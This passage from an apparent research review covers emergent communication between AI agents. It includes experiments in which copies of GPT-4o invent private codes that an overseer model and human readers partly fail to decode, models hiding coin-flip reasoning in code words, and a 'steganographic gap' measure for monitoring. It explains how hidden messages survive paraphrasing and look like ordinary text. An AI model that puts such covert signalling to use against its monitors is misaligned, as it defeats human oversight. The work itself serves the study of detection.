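| Everyday photographs | 97% | 60% | 48% |
| Computer-generated shapes | 85% | 56% | 25% |

The secrecy was far from complete, since the overseer did much better than guessing. People found the descriptions harder to interpret than the overseer did. Given GPT-4o's covert descriptions of flags, 15 volunteers chose the correct flag 31% of the time, compared with 85% for ordinary descriptions of the same maximum length.

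The middle column is the most surprising, because those partners had to invent their own code from the same pictures and still did better than the overseer. This suggests that copies of a model tend to invent similar codes. When GPT-4o described flags to a Qwen partner that lacked the code, accuracy was 43%. Some of the overseer's disadvantage may come from not knowing that a code was in use, since it read the descriptions as ordinary language.

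Messages also became harder for outsiders to read when Carmeli and colleagues asked models only for a concise language. A receiver without information about this language was about 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate on flags than one with it, and 30 to 40 points less accurate on the computer-generated shapes.

### When sender and receiver want different things

So far, the sender and receiver have wanted the same outcome, and the adversary has been a third party. If the sender's and receiver's interests conflict, each has a reason to doubt the other. With cheap talk, this mostly results in fewer messages, rather than removing private codes and leaving honest messages.

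Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, had two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only how much it valued each item. The agents took turns until one accepted the other's latest proposal, and if they ran out of turns, both got nothing. They communicated through two channels. One carried proposals, which stated the items the proposer would keep and were binding if accepted. The other carried strings of arbitrary symbols, which were not binding.

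Selfish agents, which were rewarded only for their own share, negotiated well with proposals. In one game, they worked towards an offer worth 72 points in total, out of a possible 77. When they had only the symbols, they achieved 75% of the best possible joint score on average, compared with 77% when they couldn't communicate. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol. Agents that shared their rewards did use the symbols, and their joint score rose from 95% without communication to 99%.

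To find out what the symbols conveyed, Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to read them and predict the agents' hidden values. When the agents shared rewards, the network predicted the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time, compared with 20% without any information. Its accuracy for the first agent was only 26%, so the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener. For selfish pairs, its accuracy for the second agent was 25%.

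The successful codes were still private. In one experiment, a single agent negotiated with five partners that shared its interests, and they developed a language that improved their results. The partners used the symbols quite differently even though they were all talking to the same agent, with correlations between their patterns of use ranging from −0.23 to 0.27.

Cao and colleagues cite Crawford and Sobel's theory as predicting no communication once interests differ by a finite amount. That overstates the theory, since the funder in the earlier example could still learn whether a project was cheap or expensive. The prediction is also stricter than the evidence supports. In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), the sender and receiver have targets on a circle, and each wants the receiver to choose a point close to its own target. Their conflict grows with the angle between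 the targets, called the bias, from 0 degrees, where they want the same thing, to 180 degrees, where every step towards one target is a step away from the other.

Agents learned to communicate at biases between these extremes, but they communicated less as the conflict grew, and communication became negligible at a bias of about 120 degrees. Geometry helps explain why. If the receiver guesses, each agent misses its target by 90 degrees on average. With a bias of 120 degrees, an action halfway between the two targets would reduce each miss to 60. But if the message lets the receiver locate its own target, the receiver does best by choosing that target. The sender then misses by 120 degrees, which is worse than the 90 it would average by sending nonsense.

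The paper therefore distinguishes communication, which benefits both sides, from manipulation, where a message influences the receiver in a way that harms the receiver. It revisits the negotiation game and finds that communication emerges only if both agents benefit, and that a slight change to the game is enough for competing agents to communicate.

Mutual benefit gives agents a reason to keep communicating, but it doesn't tie their messages to fixed meanings. A pair with a bias of 30 degrees can still use any symbol for any direction. The binding proposals in Cao and colleagues' game worked for selfish agents because the rules enforced them, so an agent that bluffed with a proposal could be stuck with the result.

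### Measuring how private a code is

These experiments measure private codes in different ways, by adding noise, training new eavesdroppers or testing an overseer. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) propose a more general measure, based on what a message enables its readers to do. Older definitions treat a hidden message as a departure from normal messages. They are little help with language models, because nobody has a reliable sample of normal text to compare with, and a well-hidden message may look completely normal.

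Their method compares the receiver with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both do the same task with and without the message. Let U(with) and U(without) be the best average scores that a reader can achieve in the two conditions. The usable information for each reader is

I = U(with) − U(without),

and the steganographic gap is

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel.

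The normalized gap, Δ / I_receiver, is the share of the message's value that only the receiver can use. This interpretation holds as long as the message helps the receiver and the gap is not negative.

In one test, models had to work out the final position of a coin after a series of flips, and some had learned to write their working in code words. The working raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the accuracy of a sentinel that knew part of the code by 37 points. The gap is 15 points, and the normalized gap is 15/52, or 0.29. With a sentinel that had never learned the code, the normalized gap was 0.92.

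The same calculation makes earlier results comparable. For the flags in Carmeli and colleagues' study, guessing gives 10%, so the partner with the code gained 88 points over guessing and the overseer gained 43. The normalized gap is (88 − 43)/88, or about 0.51, so roughly half of the value was private. The gap is 0.80 for the computer-generated shapes and close to 1 in Jethani and colleagues' test with single pixels of handwritten digits.

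The result depends heavily on the choice of sentinel. If the sentinel is too weak to follow an honest explanation, the gap may be positive even when there is no code. A weak sentinel can also produce a negative gap, because it starts from a lower score and has more to gain from a clear message. A sentinel that resembles the receiver may guess the code, which would shrink the gap and make the code look harmless. Anwar and colleagues saw signs of this when the receiver was a specially trained GPT-4.1. The gaps were smaller with sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than with those based on the newer GPT-5. Similarly, copies of GPT-4o could partly guess each other's codes.

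The choice of task also matters, because a text may state the answer to a sum clearly and carry a coded message about something else. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance what a hidden message might be used for. A gap of zero shows only that the sentinel gets as much from the message as the receiver does. A false statement that misleads both equally also has a gap of zero, so the measure can detect a private code but can't show that a message is honest.

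### An adversary that rewrites the message

The standard story about hidden messages comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who in 1983 described two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden agrees to pass on their letters as long as he can read them, and hopes to trick one of the prisoners with a forged or altered letter. The prisoners therefore add a code to each letter that would reveal any tampering. Simmons showed that they can hide a second message inside this code, so the warden reads a letter that looks harmless and passes on the escape plan without noticing it.

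A warden who is allowed to rewrite the letters has more power than one who only reads them, because he can destroy a hidden message without finding it. The noise in Bashkirova and colleagues' experiment worked this way, as did randomly shuffling symbols and replacing unimportant words in earlier experiments.

Rewriting removes a code only if it changes something the code depends on. Faint noise wipes out a faint pattern, but it wouldn't stop a sender from signalling the colour of a roof by drawing a road slightly too wide. Stronger rewriting would remove that signal too, at the risk of damaging the honest part of the map. In the animal game, the symbol is the entire message, so no rewriting can separate a code from the honest content. The adversary therefore needs to know which differences carry legitimate meaning. With text, it might change the wording and keep the facts, but the sender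 could still signal through its choice of facts, and those facts could still be false.

Watching and paraphrasing the text that language models send each other have so far been only partly effective because, as Anwar and colleagues note, some hidden messages look like ordinary text and some survive rewording.
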